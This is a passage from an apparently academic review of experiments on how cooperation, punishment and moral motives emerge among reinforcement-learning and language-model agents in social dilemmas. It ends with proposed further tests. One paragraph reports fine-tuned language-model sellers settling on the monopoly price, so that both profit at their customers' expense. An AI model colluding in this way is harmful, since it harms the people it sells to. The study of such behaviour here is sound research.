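*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), an older study, is the closest artificial counterpart to the evolution of preferences. It uses reinforcement learners, which start out acting at random and gradually repeat whatever brings them reward. They play in groups of five. In the game Cleanup, they collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean up pollution, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back wherever players have picked too many. In both games, players can also fine each other, giving up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

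Learning happens quickly and evolution slowly:

1. The program draws five agents from a population of 50 and lets them play for 1,000 steps.
2. Each agent receives its apples, less any fines, plus an inner reward. A small neural network calculates the inner reward from how well each of the five players has been doing lately.
3. Over many games, the agent learns to act in ways that increase the sum of the two. Its inner reward network stays the same while it learns.
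4. Meanwhile the program keeps a running average of the agent's apples less fines. This is its fitness, and the inner reward doesn't count towards it.
5. After at least four million steps of play, the program starts replacing less successful agents with copies of more successful ones. It slightly alters the copies' inner reward networks, and learning resumes.

An agent's material payoff π consists of apples and fines. The agent learns to increase its utility, which is the sum of this payoff and its inner reward. An inner reward survives only if the behaviour it causes brings in apples.

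Wang and colleagues varied who played with whom and whose inner reward they used:

| Who plays together | Inner reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | None | Total reward of 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random players | Each agent has its own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better than the first row |
| Cooperators with cooperators | Each agent has its own | Very good in both games |
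| Random players | All five share one | About as good |

With random partners, agents evolved largely selfish inner rewards (second row), as we would expect from the theorems on hidden preferences. The third and fourth rows show that bringing cooperators together helped only if the agents could also evolve a motive. In Cleanup, the program sorted agents by how long they had spent cleaning in the last game, which no agent could fake.

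In the last row, the program gave all five players the same network and scored it by their combined apples, but still scored each agent's learned behaviour by its own apples. Agents therefore never played with anyone who had a different motive. In the terms used earlier, σ was 1 for the motive, and selection acted on it only between groups. This shows that a helpful motive can evolve when the agents who have it are never grouped with selfish agents who could exploit them, but not that it could persist in mixed groups.

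The evolved motive was also a concern for other players' rewards, not for a rule. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' success rewarding. In Harvest, the evolved network was more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from picking too much. The fines remained available throughout, so the experiment doesn't show what agents would have done without them.

### Learning to punish and obey

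*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which reinforcement learners gathered 24 kinds of berry. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of every further berry from 4 points to 1. On their own, the agents never learned to avoid it.

The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that hit it with a "punishing beam" gained 15 points while the offender lost 35. Hitting an innocent agent lost the attacker 20 points. Leaving aside the time it took, firing was therefore worthwhile only for an agent that was at least 57 per cent sure its target was an offender. Under this rule, agents learned first to punish offenders and then to stop eating the berry.

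In a third version, a harmless berry was also taboo. Agents in this version ate less poison than those with only the useful taboo. They also collected more points in total during the middle of training, but not by the end. The extra offences seem to have given them more practice at punishing. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing the innocent, but those with both taboos did not. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes that pointless rules can help a group indirectly by teaching its members to enforce and follow rules in general.

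The taboo on the poisonous berry resembles Gintis's useful norms, because the benefit of obeying it comes too late for a learner to notice. Agents that had not worked out the poison's effect also could not distinguish the useful taboo from the pointless one, which supports his claim that such rules are hard to tell apart. But the agents did not internalize either taboo. They obeyed to avoid fines and punished because it earned them points, so there was no second-order free rider problem to solve.

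In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to find their own rules instead of being given them by the researchers. Each agent sees a public record of who punished whom and uses it to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour by whether the group would punish it. The agent gets an inner reward for punishing behaviour its classifier marks as punishable and an inner penalty for punishing anything else. It gets no inner reward for obeying. The same combination evolved most easily in Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, in which people punish on principle and contribute mostly to avoid fines. Vinitsky and colleagues, however, built the motive to punish into their agents, and selection never acted on it.

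In one of their games, agents replant a field with red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Agents with the motive to punish were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more than agents without it, even after subtracting their losses from punishment. Some groups settled on blue and enforced it, though no member preferred it, because chance had favoured it early on. These results partly address Odouard and colleagues' complaint that modellers choose the norm in advance.

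The norms were less stable when the classifiers kept learning. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped the learning after a fixed period, but when they let it continue in a second game, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell back. Once hardly anyone broke the rule, the classifiers may have had too few examples of violations and lost the ability to identify them. Sigmund and colleagues' punishers have a similar problem when everyone contributes, because nothing then distinguishes them from people who would never punish.

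Language-model agents have had mixed success with punishment. In preliminary results from *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), eight agents switched between strategies from an older mathematical model of punishment. When the penalties were high enough, they gave up the strategy of contributing reluctantly. The two remaining kinds of punisher then earned the same, and agents kept switching between them at random. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length became free riders in a public goods game, even though players could punish and reward each other. An agent that works out its own payoff in every round may be better at instrumental compliance, which means following a norm only when it pays.

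### Installing a motive

Developers can also give agents a motive directly instead of evolving it. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained agents on moral rewards as well as material ones. A moral reward could be, for example, a penalty for defecting on a partner who has cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, defecting on a cooperator brings 2 extra points, so any penalty above 2 removes the temptation. The penalty works like guilt, since it applies whether or not anyone else would react.

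Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used moral rewards of this kind to fine-tune a language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This removed a selfish strategy the model had previously learned, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. Good behaviour in games the model never trained on is better evidence of a lasting disposition than good behaviour in training. But if training can remove a selfish strategy, further training for profit could presumably remove a moral one.

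Frank's argument suggests that such agents should do well when others can choose whom to deal with. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) created these conditions with a prisoner's dilemma in which agents with different moral rewards select their partners. They varied how common each moral type was and examined how this affected what the agents learned. Because the researchers fixed these proportions instead of letting selection change them, the experiment can show how moral and selfish agents influence each other but not which kind would take over.

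Partner choice can also make agents cooperate without any moral reward. As *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) explains, an agent that defects gains immediately, but others can see what it did and may avoid it. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) proves that two rules for selecting partners promote cooperation among reinforcement learners if the learners' behaviour varies enough, since choosing a partner brings no benefit when everyone behaves alike. In the long run, the learners mostly end up always cooperating or always defecting.

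These learners cooperate to keep their partners, so cooperation under partner selection is poor evidence that an agent has a moral motive. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) also notes that antisocial agents could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then exploit it, which earlier work on partner selection had not explored.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned language model agents to act either as purely self-interested players or as Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*. Before fine-tuning, the agents cooperated more than their payoffs justified and responded little to incentives. The researchers worked out the best strategies for each type and used a small set of these as training examples. After fine-tuning, the two types behaved differently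 in moral dilemmas and when setting prices against a competitor.

In the pricing game, this morality extends only to the other seller. A seller with κ close to 1 chooses the price that would earn it the most if its competitor charged the same, which is the monopoly price. Both sellers profit at their customers' expense. The experiment included no selection between the two kinds of agent, so it shows that a developer can install such preferences but not that they would last.

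How morally language models act also depends on the situation. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, possibly in part because the public goods game allowed partial contributions.

### Why agents cooperate

Most of these experiments measure what agents do, but agents can cooperate for different reasons. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to distinguish these reasons in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Twelve language-model agents played a public goods game in groups of four for twenty rounds, each contributing up to 10 units per round. After every round, the researchers privately asked each agent what others typically contributed and what contribution was socially acceptable.

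Asking these questions raised contributions by between 0.6 and 1.4 units, depending on the model, because agents saw their earlier answers before choosing again. On average, an agent that had contributed 1 unit less than it considered acceptable raised its next contribution by about 0.21 units, compared with 0.17 for an agent that had contributed 1 unit less than was typical. When the researchers disrupted the groups, agents' expectations recovered faster than their contributions. As with the Spanish and Chinese players of the resource game, what agents said was right only imperfectly predicted what they did.

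In some versions, agents could also choose groupmates by reputation. They easily identified low contributors, but being unpopular did little to make those agents contribute more. Group discussion had a much larger effect.

In other experiments, agents pass on the norm itself. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose norms in ordinary language and vote on which to adopt, and everyone sees the winning norm before deciding what to do. The norm survives as a sentence that the agents read, while their underlying dispositions stay the same. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes populations that settled on shared conventions without central direction, and small committed minorities that could switch everyone to a different convention. But agents lose nothing by following a convention that everyone else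 follows, so these results have little bearing on why anyone would make a sacrifice for a norm.

### Experiments still to run

These experiments did not test several of the theory's central claims. Köster et al. and Vinitsky et al. left the punishing beam on throughout. If they switched it off after the agents had learned to obey, agents that obeyed only for instrumental reasons should drift back to free riding as they learned that it was no longer punished. Agents with an inner reward for obeying should keep obeying as long as that reward outweighed what they gave up by doing so.

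Gavrilets and Richerson's main result is also untested. Researchers could start the inner reward for punishing close to zero and let it evolve in the way that Wang and colleagues' inner rewards did, with groups competing and each agent having its own network. They could then do the same with an inner reward for contributing. If the result carries over to learning agents, the reward for punishing should evolve more readily. (Designers who build a drive to follow norms into their simulated agents, as in *Punish and Voice*, can't address this, because the drive is there from the start.)

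Lu and colleagues' method could supply agents for a test of Alger and Weibull's theorem. Researchers would train agents with different values of κ, fix how strongly similar agents tend to meet each other (σ), and repeatedly copy the agents that earned the most. If the theorem holds, the average κ should approach σ. Making the agents' motives visible and adding agents that fake the signs of a conscience would also test Frank's argument, including his prediction that internalizers, once common, can persist despite a moderate amount of fraud.

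Testing Gintis's explanation would require agents that differ in how readily they adopt rules of any kind. An experiment could start from the berry game, using the taboo on poisonous berries as the useful norm, and add a second taboo that leaves more food for others but harms whoever obeys it. Selection would act on agents' readiness to adopt rules, and agents could also evolve to be selective about which rules they adopt. If capable agents kept the first taboo and dropped the second, altruism could not hitchhike on useful norms among them.
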